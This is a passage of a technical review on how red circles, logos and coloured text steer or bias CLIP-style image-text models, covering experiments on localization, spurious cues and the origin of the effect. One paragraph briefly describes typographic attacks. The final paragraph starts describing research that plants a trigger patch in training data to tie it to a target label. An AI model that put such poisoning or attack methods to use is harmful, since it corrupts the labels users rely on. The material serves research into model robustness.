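# Drawn and Written Marks as Spurious Cues in Contrastive Image-Text Models

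## How image-text models assign labels, and when a mark is a spurious cue

OpenAI released CLIP, the best-known contrastive image-text model, in January 2021. It consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training on web images and their captions adjusts the networks until an image and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify an image with the trained networks, a user writes a few candidate labels, computes their embeddings, and picks the label whose embedding is closest to the image's. Generative vision-language models, which answer in text about an image, often reuse an image network of this kind.

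Drawing on an image can change the label a model assigns to it. In *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023) took a random photograph of a man and a woman from COCO, a standard dataset of everyday scenes. They used CLIP to score it against four sentences, which described it as an image of a woman, a man, a missing person or a suspected murderer. Then they drew a red circle around the man in one copy and the woman in another, and scored both copies. CLIP got the apparent gender of the circled person right, but the scores for "missing person" and "suspected murderer" also tended to go up, although the people themselves had not changed.

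The circle is a mark, which is something that a person or a device adds on top of a picture. Drawn marks are shapes such as circles and arrows, and written marks are words, logos and stamps. The lettering on the side of a police van isn't a mark, because it is part of the van.

### What the training rewards

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs collected from the web. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ pairs. The image network produces a vector $u_i$ for image $i$, the text network produces a vector $v_j$ for caption $j$, and the program rescales both to length 1. Their dot product $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j$ is then the cosine of the angle between them, which measures their similarity. These similarities form an $N \times N$ grid, with the $N$ true pairs on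 the diagonal and $N^2 - N$ false pairs elsewhere. CLIP's training used batches of 32,768, so each step involved about a billion false pairs.

The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\alpha s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the correct caption for image $i$, out of the $N$ captions in the batch. Its logarithm is zero only when that probability is 1. The second fraction is the probability of the correct image for a given caption, out of the $N$ images. The scale $\alpha$ controls how sharply a difference in similarity turns into a difference in probability. Training also adjusts $\alpha$, which starts at about 14, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

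Under this formula, any image feature that helps to separate the right caption from the wrong ones lowers the loss, whether or not it is part of an object. For example, a batch might contain twenty photographs of men in streets, one of which has a red circle on it and a caption about a police search. The man and the street do little to identify that caption, since the other nineteen captions also describe men in streets. The circle helps much more if circles and police searches appear together elsewhere in the data. What the networks learn therefore depends partly on which wrong captions are in the batch. *Improved baselines for vision-language pre-training* (2023) lists this dependence among the method's weaknesses. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) similarly explain that CLIP's embeddings give heavy weight to text and faces because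 these identifying features often help to match an image with its caption.

An easy feature can also keep a model from learning harder ones. If $p_i$ is the first fraction above, the derivative of $-\log p_i$ with respect to the similarity of the true pair is $-\alpha(1-p_i)$, which approaches 0 as $p_i$ approaches 1. Once a cue is enough to identify the true pair, training therefore does little to make the model learn anything else about the picture.

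In *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024) gave every image in two captioned photo collections its own number, pasted the number onto the image as handwritten digits, and added it to the end of the image's captions. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these images and captions and trained a smaller model, VSE++, on them from scratch. Both models matched images to captions perfectly when the digits were present at test time. Without the digits, VSE++ scored zero and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning.

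The control conditions matter more for the red circle. CLIP's score did not drop when the digits appeared only on the images or only in the captions, or when every pair carried the same digit. So a mark becomes useful in training only if it varies from image to image and the captions vary with it. A circle that tends to appear with words like "missing" or "wanted" would meet this condition, but a decoration placed at random on web pages would not. The experiment is artificial, since no mark on the web identifies its caption as reliably as a serial number does, and the experiment can't establish which cues CLIP picked up in its original training.

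### From similarities to a label

Zero-shot classification means choosing a label in this way with no further training on the task. The user puts each of $K$ label names into a short sentence such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text network turns the sentences into vectors $v_1, \dots, v_K$. For an image with embedding $u$, the probability of label $k$ is

$$p(k)=\frac{e^{\alpha\, u\cdot v_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{K}e^{\alpha\, u\cdot v_m}}$$

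This function, the softmax, is the same one as in the loss, with a list of labels in place of a batch of captions.

A small change in similarity can change the label a model assigns. In an invented example with a scale of 100, a photograph has a similarity of 0.25 with "person" and 0.24 with "missing person". The odds in favor of "person" are $e^{100 \times 0.01} = e \approx 2.7$ to 1, or 73% against 27%. If a red circle raises the similarity with "missing person" by 0.02 and leaves the other unchanged, the odds reverse, and "missing person" gets 73%.

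| | "person" | "missing person" |
|---|---|---|
| Without the circle | 0.25 (73%) | 0.24 (27%) |
| With the circle | 0.25 (27%) | 0.26 (73%) |

A cosine gap of only 0.01 produces the seemingly confident 73%. At the starting scale of about 14, the same gap would give 54% and 46%, but the ranking would still flip. Small marks matter most where two labels are already close. If "suspected murderer" were added as a candidate label for the unmarked photograph, with a cosine of 0.20, it would get under 1%, and raising its cosine to 0.22 would still leave it under 4%.

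The percentages are also relative to the list of labels. They add up to 100% whatever the labels are, so "missing person" at 73% means only that this label fits the image better than the others listed. Drawing a circle on the image can't produce that label if the user didn't list it.

### The same embedding with a trained classifier

Many users skip the label sentences and instead fit a linear classifier to CLIP's image embeddings, using labelled examples from their own task. The classifier gives each label $k$ the score $w_k \cdot u + b_k$ and picks the label with the highest score. Radford and colleagues point out that the zero-shot rule is also a linear classifier. Its weights come from the text network, which computes them from the wording of each label, rather than from labelled examples.

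A mark can therefore affect the zero-shot rule and the trained classifier differently. Suppose it moves the image embedding by a small vector $\delta$. In the zero-shot rule, the gap between the scores of labels $a$ and $b$ changes by $\alpha (v_a - v_b)\cdot\delta$, which depends on the associations that CLIP learned from web captions. In the trained classifier, the gap changes by $(w_a - w_b)\cdot\delta$, which depends on whether marked images in the user's own data mostly had label $a$ or label $b$. A circle might push a photograph towards "missing person" under the zero-shot rule but have no effect on a trained classifier for dog breeds. Or a stamp with no meaning on the web might determine the output of a hospital's trained classifier because the hospital stamped mainly one kind of scan.

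Having only a few labelled images makes it harder to tell which visual concept a label refers to. Radford and colleagues note that one image contains many concepts, so a handful of labelled images is consistent with many guesses. A sentence reduces this ambiguity by naming the concept.

The embedding still strongly influences which cues a trained classifier picks up. Kauffmann and colleagues fitted classifiers for eight kinds of truck on embeddings from several models with the same basic architecture. When they pasted a logo onto every test image, accuracy with CLIP's embeddings fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 83.2% with embeddings from a network trained on image labels alone, and from 74.8% to 74.5% with those from a network trained on images without any text. The truck photographs were the same for every model, so the labelled data alone can't explain the difference,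 and CLIP's embeddings must have made the logo unusually easy for the classifier to use.

### Patches, the class token and attention heads

A mark can affect a label only if it changes the image embedding. Most CLIP models in use encode images with a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into square patches and gives each patch a vector. At a resolution of 336 by 336 pixels, a ViT-L/14 model cuts the image into 576 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The red circle in most of the tests by Shtedritski and colleagues had a radius of about 20 pixels at that resolution, so its outline crossed roughly a dozen patches.

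One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no patch. In each layer, attention heads copy information from the patches into the class token, and its final state becomes the image embedding. To update the class token, each head computes a weight $a_j$ for every vector $x_j$ (the patches and the class token itself), with the weights adding up to 1, and then copies in the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j V x_j$. The weights determine where the information comes from, and the matrix $V$, which differs from head to head, what kind of information the head copies.

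Combining an image's patches into a single embedding loses some of the image's content. In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote image embeddings as weighted sums of word embeddings to see which concepts remained. For a picture with a dog in the middle of a table, "dog" was among the strongest concepts. When the dog was near the edge, "dog" disappeared from the list. In similar pictures, patches elsewhere in the network still drew on the off-centre objects, but the class token's weights were concentrated in the centre. After the researchers drew a red circle around the dog, "pets" and "dog" returned, but "toddler" also appeared and ranked above "dog".

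A mark can affect the embedding in two ways. It can shift the attention weights so that more information comes from the patches near it, or the attention heads can copy information about the mark itself. Both can happen at once.

### Pointer, evidence or attack

The COCO photograph seems to show this. The circle helped CLIP get one person's gender right by pointing to that person, and the answer still depended on the person's appearance. But the circle also raised the score for "missing person", and there the circle itself counted as evidence for the label. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that CLIP learned this association from images in missing-person reports and police footage. This remains a hypothesis because they did not have the full training data, but they searched part of it and found 70 images with drawn marks. They also measured a shift towards criminal labels across many pictures.

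It is hard to tell from outputs alone whether a mark acts as evidence or as emphasis. In *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026) rendered short sentences containing both praise and criticism as images, and changed only the colour of some words. Qwen2-VL-7B, a generative model, rated the sentences more positively when the positive words were green or blue, and more negatively when the negative words were red. The colour could have acted as evidence, or equally as emphasis, since a coloured word stands out from black ones. Their test on CLIP is cleaner because it used single words, which had no other words to stand out from. Hue alone moved the image embedding along a good-bad direction, with green scoring high and blue low. Blue therefore lowered the score in CLIP but raised Qwen2-VL-7B's ratings when applied to positive words, so the two results match only loosely. The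 CLIP result still supports the idea that incidental styling can count as evidence, though drawn shapes may behave differently from coloured text.

Someone can also add a mark as an attack, to make the model assign a particular wrong label. In a typographic attack, the mark is a misleading word. The model may process it the same way as an innocent caption or circle, but the risk is greater because an attacker can choose the most effective mark and when to use it, even if such marks are rare in ordinary pictures.

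### When evidence is spurious

A spurious cue is a feature that helps to predict a label in some data but does not make the label true. A circle drawn around a person in a photograph is a spurious cue for "missing person", because erasing it would not change whether the person is missing. The same circle is good evidence for "a photograph that someone has annotated", so whether a cue is spurious depends on the label. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, so the circle is a sensible clue to the caption if circled people on the web tend to have captions about missing persons. The mistake occurs when a user reads the matching caption as a fact about the person.

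A model that relies on a spurious cue can still give right answers, which hides the problem. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the posture of the person asking. Kauffmann and colleagues describe it as being "right for the wrong reasons". A test set from the same source as the training data contains the same cue, so accuracy looks fine. Errors begin when the cue is missing or appears in the wrong place.

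The hardest cases are marks that carry real information. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 archived photographs of skin lesions, 100 of them malignant, and doctors circled the 170 lesions that worried them, of which 80 were malignant and 90 harmless. A circled lesion in this archive is malignant 47% of the time and an uncircled one about 2% of the time. The circle is a strong predictor because it records the opinion of somebody who examined the patient, but it is still the wrong basis for a diagnosis. A classifier that relies on it only repeats the doctor's suspicion, and can't help with a new photograph that nobody has looked at yet. In a clinic where a nurse circles every lesion before taking the picture, the circle carries no information, and the same classifier would call far too many harmless lesions malignant.

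## How a drawn circle directs the model to one part of an image

CLIP produces one embedding for a whole image, and that embedding doesn't directly give the position of any object. In 2023 Shtedritski and colleagues found that drawing a red circle on the image makes it possible to locate objects without further training. They made many copies of an image, drew the circle in a different place on each, and checked which copy best matched a given text. They used this method to find the named parts of an animal and the object that a sentence describes.

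To find a bird's beak, for example, a program lists candidate locations, makes one copy of the photograph for each, and draws a circle at that location. CLIP then compares every copy with the sentence "This is the beak of a bird." If $i_a$ is the copy with a circle at location $a$, $A$ is the set of candidate locations and $t$ is the sentence, the answer is

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a\in A}\; s(i_a,t)$$

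where $s$ is the cosine similarity. The older way to direct an image model to one place is cropping. The formula stays the same, but $i_a$ is then a small cut-out around the location, enlarged to the size the model expects.

### Matching animal parts to their names

The first experiment used CUB, a dataset of bird photographs in which annotators have marked the positions of parts such as the beak, the tail and the left leg. For each photograph, the program received lists of the part names and positions and had to match the names to the positions. The model was the ViT-L/14 version of CLIP at 336 by 336 pixels.

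| CUB, share correct | Find the location for a name | With the matching step | Find the name for a location | With the matching step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.2% | | 8.2% | |
| Crop | 15.8% | 25.5% | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Red circle | 46.5% | 58.2% | 29.5% | 56.5% |

The matching step uses the fact that each name belongs to exactly one position. Without it, several names can end up at the same place, usually because that place scores well with every text. Suppose that, after conversion to positive scores, "beak" gets 8 at the bird's head and 2 at its tail, while "tail" gets 6 at the head and 4 at the tail. Both names would go to the head. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm corrects this by first dividing each location's scores by their total, which is 14 for the head and 6 for the tail. "Tail" then has 0.43 at the head and 0.67 at the tail, so it moves to the right place, and "beak" stays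 at the head with 0.57 against 0.33. The algorithm next does the same for each name, and alternates between the two until every row and column of the grid adds up to 1. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front of the similarity, which taken literally would favour the worst matches. It is presumably a slip.)

The 58.2% therefore depends on knowing all the parts and their positions in advance. Even without the matching step, the circle beats cropping, with 46.5% against 15.8%. It also beat cropping on a second dataset, SPair-71k, where Shtedritski and colleagues named the marked points on six kinds of animal by hand. With the matching step, the circle found the right location for between 52.8% and 67.6% of the names, depending on the animal, and cropping for between 23.9% and 37.5%.

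In a harder version of the task, the program had no list of positions and tried the circle at up to 900 points on a 30 by 30 grid, after a separate method had removed points in the background. A guess counted as correct if its distance from the correct position was within a tenth of the longer side of the box around the bird. On CUB, the circle got 45.2%, compared with 21.3% for cropping and 8.3% for random guessing. With the background points left in, the figures were 32.3%, 16.9% and 1.1%, so a good part of the circle's success here came from removing those points.

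### Finding the object that a sentence describes

The second job was to find an object from a description such as "the white little lamb". An object detector supplied the candidate boxes, and CLIP scored one copy of the image for each box, with the circle drawn around that box's contents. An answer counted as correct if the overlap between the chosen box and the annotators' box was more than half of the area the two covered together.

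Some candidates, such as faces, stand out so much that they score well with any sentence. To correct for this, Shtedritski and colleagues subtracted each copy's average similarity with a set $Q$ of other descriptions, 500 of them, drawn at random:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_{a\in A}\left[s(i_a,t)-\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{t'\in Q}s(i_a,t')\right]$$

Suppose a circled face scores 0.27 with the right sentence and 0.26 with random ones, while a circled coat scores 0.26 and 0.23. The coat is chosen because its margin is 0.03 and the face's is only 0.01. Subtracting the score with random sentences serves the same purpose as dividing by column totals in the matching step, but it doesn't need a complete list of names.

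The circle was compared with *ReCLIP* (2022), which isolates each candidate both by cropping and by blurring everything around it. Its full version adds hand-written rules for words such as "left" and "bigger". The test sets come from RefCOCO, RefCOCOg and RefCOCO+, three collections of descriptions of COCO photographs. The first two include descriptions that mention relations between objects, while RefCOCO+ describes only appearance.

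| Share correct | Crop and blur | Crop and blur, with relation rules | Circle only | Circle, with blurred and grey copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO, people (test A) | 43.5% | 46.1% | 50.2% | 58.6% |
| RefCOCO, other objects (test B) | 39.0% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 39.9% |
| RefCOCO+, people (test A) | 50.1% | 50.1% | 54.7% | 63.9% |
| RefCOCO+, other objects (test B) | 43.9% | 45.1% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
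| RefCOCOg, test | 57.2% | 59.0% | 53.0% | 58.9% |

The best-known result is 63.9% on people in RefCOCO+, against 50.1% for ReCLIP. The results in the last column combine three copies of the image for each candidate: one with only the circle added, one with everything outside the circle blurred, and one with everything outside it in grey. The two extra copies account for 9.2 of the 13.8 points by which the method beats ReCLIP on that set. The circle alone does better than cropping and blurring on people, but slightly worse on other objects and 4 points worse on RefCOCOg.

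Each method also used the pair of CLIP models that suited it best, but the choice of models doesn't explain the circle's lead. With the pair used for the circle, the crop-and-blur baseline gets only 46.4% on people in RefCOCO+.

The full method clearly loses to the baseline on other objects in RefCOCO, with 39.9% against 47.1%. The baseline's relation rules add about 8 points, and without them it gets 39.0%, so cropping doesn't explain its lead. A marked copy of the image still shows which objects are to the left of others, but CLIP seems to make little use of this. *ReCLIP* also reports that CLIP handles spatial relations poorly.

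Zhuang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *FALIP*, repeated the test independently with a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16. They used the annotators' boxes as candidates and the circle with no extra copies and no subtraction. The model picked the right object 41.3% of the time on average over the eight test splits, compared with 21.5% for unmarked images, where the pick is arbitrary because every copy is the same. The subtraction was less reliable than the circle. With detector boxes, it lowered the circle's accuracy on people in RefCOCO+ from 41.7% to 36.8%, although it had raised accuracy on every split in the original experiments.

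### Why marking can beat cropping

A crop removes everything around the location. A tight crop of a bird's leg may not show which way the bird is facing, so the model can't use it to tell "left leg" from "right leg". *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) points out that the crop is also blurred, because a small cut-out has to fill the model's whole input. Drawing a circle on the image keeps the whole picture at its normal sharpness and hides only the pixels under the line.

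The results fit this account. The circle's advantage over cropping is largest for small parts and shrinks or disappears for whole objects, which a crop shows almost completely. But missing context and blur would both produce this pattern, so we can't tell from it which one matters.

A test on a newer model helps to separate them. In *LoCaR*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) used SigLIP 2, a contrastive image-text model from Google, to search 2,600 images for the one that contained a described object. They compared the description with crops of the candidate objects in each image. The right image came first for 19.3% of the descriptions when they blurred the background inside the crops, but for only 16.5% when they painted it white, with the same crops and enlargement. Even blurred context therefore seems to help, although an object on pure white may also be unfamiliar to the model. Embeddings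 of the whole images found the right one 22.8% of the time, and combining the whole-image and crop scores raised this to 26.0%.

Besides keeping the context, the circle has to single out a location. Zhuang and colleagues studied how it does this inside CLIP. In their attention maps, the class token attends more to the patches in the marked area, and the heads in the last four layers change most. When they doubled the change that the circle causes in those heads, average accuracy rose from 41.3% to 45.2%, so at least part of the effect comes from these heads.

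They also combined attention weights from the circled image with the content for the heads to copy from the unmarked one. Average accuracy was 39.0%, slightly below the 41.3% for the ordinary circle. Zhuang and colleagues stress the drop as a sign that weights and content from the same image belong together, but its small size seems more informative. It suggests that the circle helps with localization mostly by changing which patches the heads copy from, and that information about the circle itself adds little. However, if they combined the images this way in only some of the layers, information about the circle could still have come through the others.

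### Which shapes and colours work best

Shtedritski and colleagues compared marks on the bird-part task, without the matching step. They varied the size and colour of each shape, and the size of each coloured circle. The last column below appears to give the spread across those variations, in percentage points.

| Mark | Best setting | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, all colours | 46.5% | 33.5% | 4.5 |
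| Arrow, all colours | 36.3% | 28.3% | 3.1 |
| Square, all colours | 36.3% | 24.1% | 3.6 |
| Cross, all colours | 34.5% | 21.5% | 6.3 |
| Red circle | 46.5% | 36.4% | 5.1 |
| Green circle | 43.3% | 34.3% | 4.2 |
| Purple circle | 41.9% | 34.0% | 3.7 |
| Blue circle | 41.1% | 32.7% | 3.9 |
| Yellow circle | 40.8% | 32.4% | 4.0 |

The circle is probably the best of these shapes for this task. Its average is 12 points above the cross's, and its best setting is 10 points above the best setting of any other shape. The order of the other shapes is less certain, since the arrow and the square have the same best result. The cross may come last because it covers the point it is meant to show. Its average of 21.5% is still above the 15.8% for cropping, so the method doesn't depend on one particular shape.

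The ranking of colours is much weaker. Red beats yellow by 4.0 points on average, but changing the size of a red circle typically changes its result by more than that. Red could still be the best colour at every size, but the averages can't show whether it is. However, its lead doesn't carry over to finding described objects, where thin red and thin purple circles both average 43.7% over the eight test splits, green and yellow average 43.2%, and blue averages 42.8%. Red comes first on only two of the eight splits.

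Thickness made more difference than colour. Doubling the width of the red circle's line from 0.5% to 1% of the image's longer side lowered the average from 43.7% to 37.6%, below the 39.2% for a red rectangle of the same width. At 2%, the circle's average rose to 41.6%. This uneven pattern is a reason not to treat any one setting as the best in general. The table's 46.5% for red circles is also probably slightly too high, because it is the best of many settings tried on the same birds.

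*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile* (2025) used different markers to test how well generative models judge the relative depth of marked points, and also found no style that was best or worst for all models. Changing the markers from red to blue had a large effect on some models, possibly because they had learned to expect the benchmark's default red circles. Replacing the circles with squares moved InternVL3 from fourth place to eighth.

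*ActionLens* (2026) swapped red and blue boxes around the same person in 2,000 questions about video clips. Accuracy changed by about 2 points or less in each of four models, and only Gemma-4-E4B showed a preference for red that chance would not easily explain. But between 8% and 22% of individual answers changed with the colour, depending on the model.

### Newer contrastive models

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the circle experiments on SigLIP 2 or on MetaCLIP 2, a similar model from Meta. Hossain and colleagues tested SigLIP 2 with crops and no drawn marks. *LAS-CLIP* (Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) compares the red circle with its own method, a small trained add-on that steers attention without drawing anything. The add-on does better on every split of the three RefCOCO collections, but the paper reuses the circle's 2023 figures, and all the models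 involved are OpenAI's original CLIP models.

The evidence that a drawn circle directs a contrastive model to one part of an image comes mainly from models released in 2021 and 2022, and it is strong for the larger ones. Newer models had different training data, and nobody appears to have checked whether the effect is weaker or stronger in them.

### What this means for the label of a whole image

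Finding a location and choosing a label use the same similarities but compare them differently. Roughly, the similarity between a circled image and a text has three parts:

$$s(i_a,t)\approx b(t)+m(t)+\ell(a,t)$$

Here $b(t)$ is the similarity of the unmarked image with the text, $m(t)$ is what a circle adds wherever it is, and $\ell(a,t)$ is what its position adds. To find a location, the program keeps the text fixed and compares copies of the image with the circle in different places. The first two parts are the same for every copy, so they cancel, and only the position matters. To classify an image, a user keeps the image fixed and compares texts, so all three parts affect the result. If a red circle raises the similarity with "missing person" wherever it is, it doesn't affect the search for an object, but it can change a label. Good localization results therefore don't show that a circle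 is harmless in classification.

In the bird experiment, the column for naming a given location tests classification directly. The circle marks one part of the bird, and CLIP has to choose the right name from the list. Without the matching step, it is right 29.5% of the time, compared with 46.5% when it has to find the location for a given name. Its accuracy is much lower partly because some names fit a picture of a bird better than others wherever the circle is. But 29.5% is still more than three times the rate of random guessing, so the circle's position affects which label CLIP chooses even when the bird and the list of labels stay the same.

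A drawn circle can also direct the model by accident in any picture with more than one thing in it. Suppose an insurance company uses CLIP to sort photographs into "car" and "bicycle", and a customer photographs her damaged bicycle in front of a parked car. If she circles a scratch on the car only to show that the scratch was already there, the circle could make CLIP more likely to choose "car".

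A circle can lower accuracy even when it is in the right place. Zhuang and colleagues drew red circles around the main object in the images of four classification datasets and classified the images with the ViT-B/16 model. Accuracy fell on all four: from 54.2% to 44.2% on the 200 bird species of CUB, from 56.5% to 52.4% on 120 dog breeds, from 64.9% to 62.8% on the 919 everyday categories of ImageNet-S, and from 78.2% to 77.5% on a dataset with only two labels, waterbird and landbird.

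Zhuang and colleagues think that the added red spoils fine details of the object. That would explain why the loss is greatest for bird species, which often differ only in small patches of colour and have labels with very similar scores. For ImageNet-S, Dinh-Duc and colleagues report a similar drop with ViT-B/16, from 66.5% to 65.4%, and almost none with the larger ViT-L/14, from 73.5% to 73.4%. Even where the average barely changed, the circle may have changed individual predictions, correcting about as many as it spoiled.

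## Why the models respond to drawn marks

No task in CLIP's training explicitly taught it that a circle means "look here". Shtedritski and colleagues think it learned this human convention from web images, where people circle a detail so that readers will notice it, and the caption often describes that detail. For example, a photograph of a crowded harbour might have a circle around one small ship and a caption about that ship. A model that gives more weight to whatever is inside the circle will match the image to its caption more easily, so training rewards it for doing so. The rival account is that an image network may attend to anything that stands out, including a bright, saturated shape.

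### Marked images in the training data

If CLIP learned a convention, its training data must contain marked images. OpenAI has not released that data, but it includes YFCC15M, a public collection of 15 million captioned photographs. Shtedritski and colleagues trained a detector for drawn annotations on top of two CLIP image networks and used it to rank 6 million of these photographs. They checked the 10,000 highest-scoring ones by hand and found 70 with annotations, or about one in 86,000 of the photographs ranked.

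Circles made up 73% of the annotations, and rectangles made up the rest. Red was the most common color at 65%, followed by yellow at 10% and blue and white at 7% each, with black, green and purple sharing the remainder. Red circles alone accounted for 44% of the annotations. One caption introduces "a detail from the photo" and describes a man who seems to be carrying a gun. Pairings like this could teach a model to associate a circle with the detail that the caption describes.

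The 70 images are a minimum for those 6 million, because the detector may have ranked other marked images below the 10,000 that were inspected. The search covered only 1.5% of CLIP's 400 million training pairs. At the same rate, the full set would contain about 4,700 marked images. The true number could be much higher, since news sites and forums probably use circles more often than people who share their own photographs.

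The search can't show that these images caused the response, because they would be in the data even if CLIP just reacts to any bright ring. A somewhat better test is whether the most common marks also work best, which is only partly true. Red and circles ranked first both in the search and in the bird-part experiment. For the other colours, the order was roughly reversed. Yellow was the most common after red but had the lowest average accuracy, while green and purple were among the rarest and ranked second and third in accuracy. Arrows did better than squares on average, yet the search found none, possibly because the detector was poor at finding them.

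These comparisons use only a few images and show small differences in accuracy, so they don't refute the convention account. They do suggest that any convention CLIP learned was mostly about outlines in general, with red having a small advantage at best.

Searching the captions would miss most marks, though it would be easier than searching the images. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) counted the word "arrow" in the text used to train LLaVA-1.5, a generative vision-language model. The word appeared in 0.20% of the 558,128 samples from the first training stage, and only 0.03% described an arrow's direction. This scarcity may help explain why models did little better than chance at reading the direction of arrows in diagrams. However, the count omits arrows that appear in an image but aren't mentioned in the text. Similarly, a search for "circle" would miss one of the marked photographs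 in YFCC15M, which is captioned "Pirate Ship".

### Larger models and larger datasets

If CLIP learned the response from rare examples, the response should be stronger in models that have seen more data and have more capacity to learn from it. Shtedritski and colleagues compared how well models locate the named parts of birds. The figures below include the matching step. Random guessing scores 8.2%.

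| Model | Training pairs | Parameters in the image network | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 400 million | 87 million | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 400 million | 86 million | 22.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 400 million | 304 million | 47.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 400 million | 304 million | 58.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 2 billion | 87 million | 19.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 2 billion | 304 million | 33.9% |
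| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 2 billion | 632 million | 45.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 2 billion | 1.84 billion | 50.4% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, YFCC15M only | 15 million | 86 million | 14.0% |
| CLIP ViT-L/16, YFCC15M only | 15 million | 303 million | 15.0% |
| SLIP ViT-L/16, YFCC15M only | 15 million | 303 million | 24.6% |

Accuracy triples between OpenAI's smallest model and its best one. Some of the gain comes from image resolution, since the two ViT-L/14 models have the same number of parameters but differ in accuracy by 10 points. Smaller patches seem to matter less, because going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches adds only 3 points.

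A larger model might also just be better at recognising birds. In *Learning Visual Prompts for Guiding the Attention of Vision Transformers*, Rezaei, Jalili Sabet and colleagues (2024) used a program to design a ring-shaped mark for each model, then measured how accurately the model named the bird part inside the ring. Between CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, accuracy with the ring rose from 11.4% to 29.7%, but accuracy with a crop rose only from 15.6% to 18.5%. Better bird recognition should have helped with both, so most of the gain with the ring seems to come from a better response to the mark. The two models' rings differed in colour and size, so the comparison is not perfectly matched.

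A larger model helps only when there is enough training data. Among the CLIP models trained on YFCC15M alone, the large one does barely better than the base one. SLIP, which adds an image-only training task, gets 24.6% from the same photographs, including the same marked ones, so the result also depends on how much the network learns from each image.

The convention account has trouble explaining the models trained on LAION-2B, a public set of 2.3 billion English image-caption pairs. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. Its ViT-L/14 was trained on five times as much data as OpenAI's model of the same size, but scores 33.9% against 47.9%. Only the largest OpenCLIP model, which has six times as many parameters, scores slightly higher than OpenAI's ViT-L/14. The two ViT-B/32 models score about the same, but this is weak evidence because models of that size hardly follow the circle with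 either dataset.

Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that LAION's filtering favoured attractive pictures and threw out annotated ones, but they did not test this. Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, describe a different filter, in which LAION's creators removed image-text pairs whose similarity was below 0.28 according to one of OpenAI's CLIP models. *LAION-5B* (2022) also lists a watermark score for each image, which users can filter by. The similarity cut-off could have removed marked images if CLIP gave low scores to captions about a small circled detail, but that is also a guess. A count of drawn marks in LAION-2B would test both ideas, but nobody appears to have published one.

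### Is the circle simply conspicuous?

Shtedritski and colleagues argue that conspicuousness doesn't explain the response to drawn marks. Red is common in photographs, so the rarer purple should stand out more, yet red circles did better. This is weak evidence, because red's small lead on the bird task doesn't carry over to finding described objects. Red also contrasts well with leaves and sky, so it may be more conspicuous than purple in bird photographs.

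Models that learned without captions provide a better test. DINOv2 learned from images alone and DeiT from images with category labels, so neither could have learned from captions that the circled part of a picture is the important part. If a red circle attracts attention just by being conspicuous, it should do so in these models too.

Rezaei and colleagues put marks at random places in 1,000 COCO photographs and measured the attention paid to the patches under each mark. If $a_0$ is the attention without the mark and $a_1$ the attention with it, the gain is

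$$g=\frac{a_1-a_0}{a_0}$$

A rise from 0.4% to 1.2% of the total attention, for example, is a gain of 2. In each of the two CLIP models, a plain red circle attracted about as much attention as a mark designed to attract the most attention in that model. In DINOv2 and DeiT, the circle attracted far less attention than the mark designed for each model.

The program designed each mark by adjusting the colours of a small patch, placed at random positions in about 13,000 photographs, until the class token's attention gathered around it. It used no captions or labels, and the model stayed fixed. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a ring that could have taken any colour became solid red, and when the patch was a square, a red circle appeared inside it. The result for CLIP ViT-B/32 was mostly pink, and the patterns for the other models were different. I find this more convincing than the comparison of five hand-picked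 colours, because no one specified red in advance.

The DINOv2 result covers only attention, not labels, and it shows only that the response was weaker than to a designed mark, not that there was no response. The models also differ in their training images and methods, so the lack of captions may not be the cause of the weaker response. Comparing raw attention between models would be even riskier, because *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) found strong artifacts in the attention maps of CLIP and DeiT III, a later version of DeiT, but few in DINOv2's. Comparing two marks within the same model largely avoids that problem.

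Attracting attention is also not enough to make a circle useful. In CLIP ViT-B/32, a red circle attracts about as much attention as the designed mark, but the model names the part inside its designed ring less accurately than it names a crop. Conspicuousness could explain why the class token attends to the ring, but not why the larger model makes so much better use of what is inside. On balance, the evidence favours a learned response, probably with some help from conspicuousness.

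### How few pairs can tie a mark to a label

A model may be able to learn from marked images even if they make up only one in 86,000. Security researchers have tested this kind of learning under controlled conditions by planting a trigger. They add a small patch to some training images, pair those images with captions about one target label, and check whether the model later assigns that label to other images with the patch.

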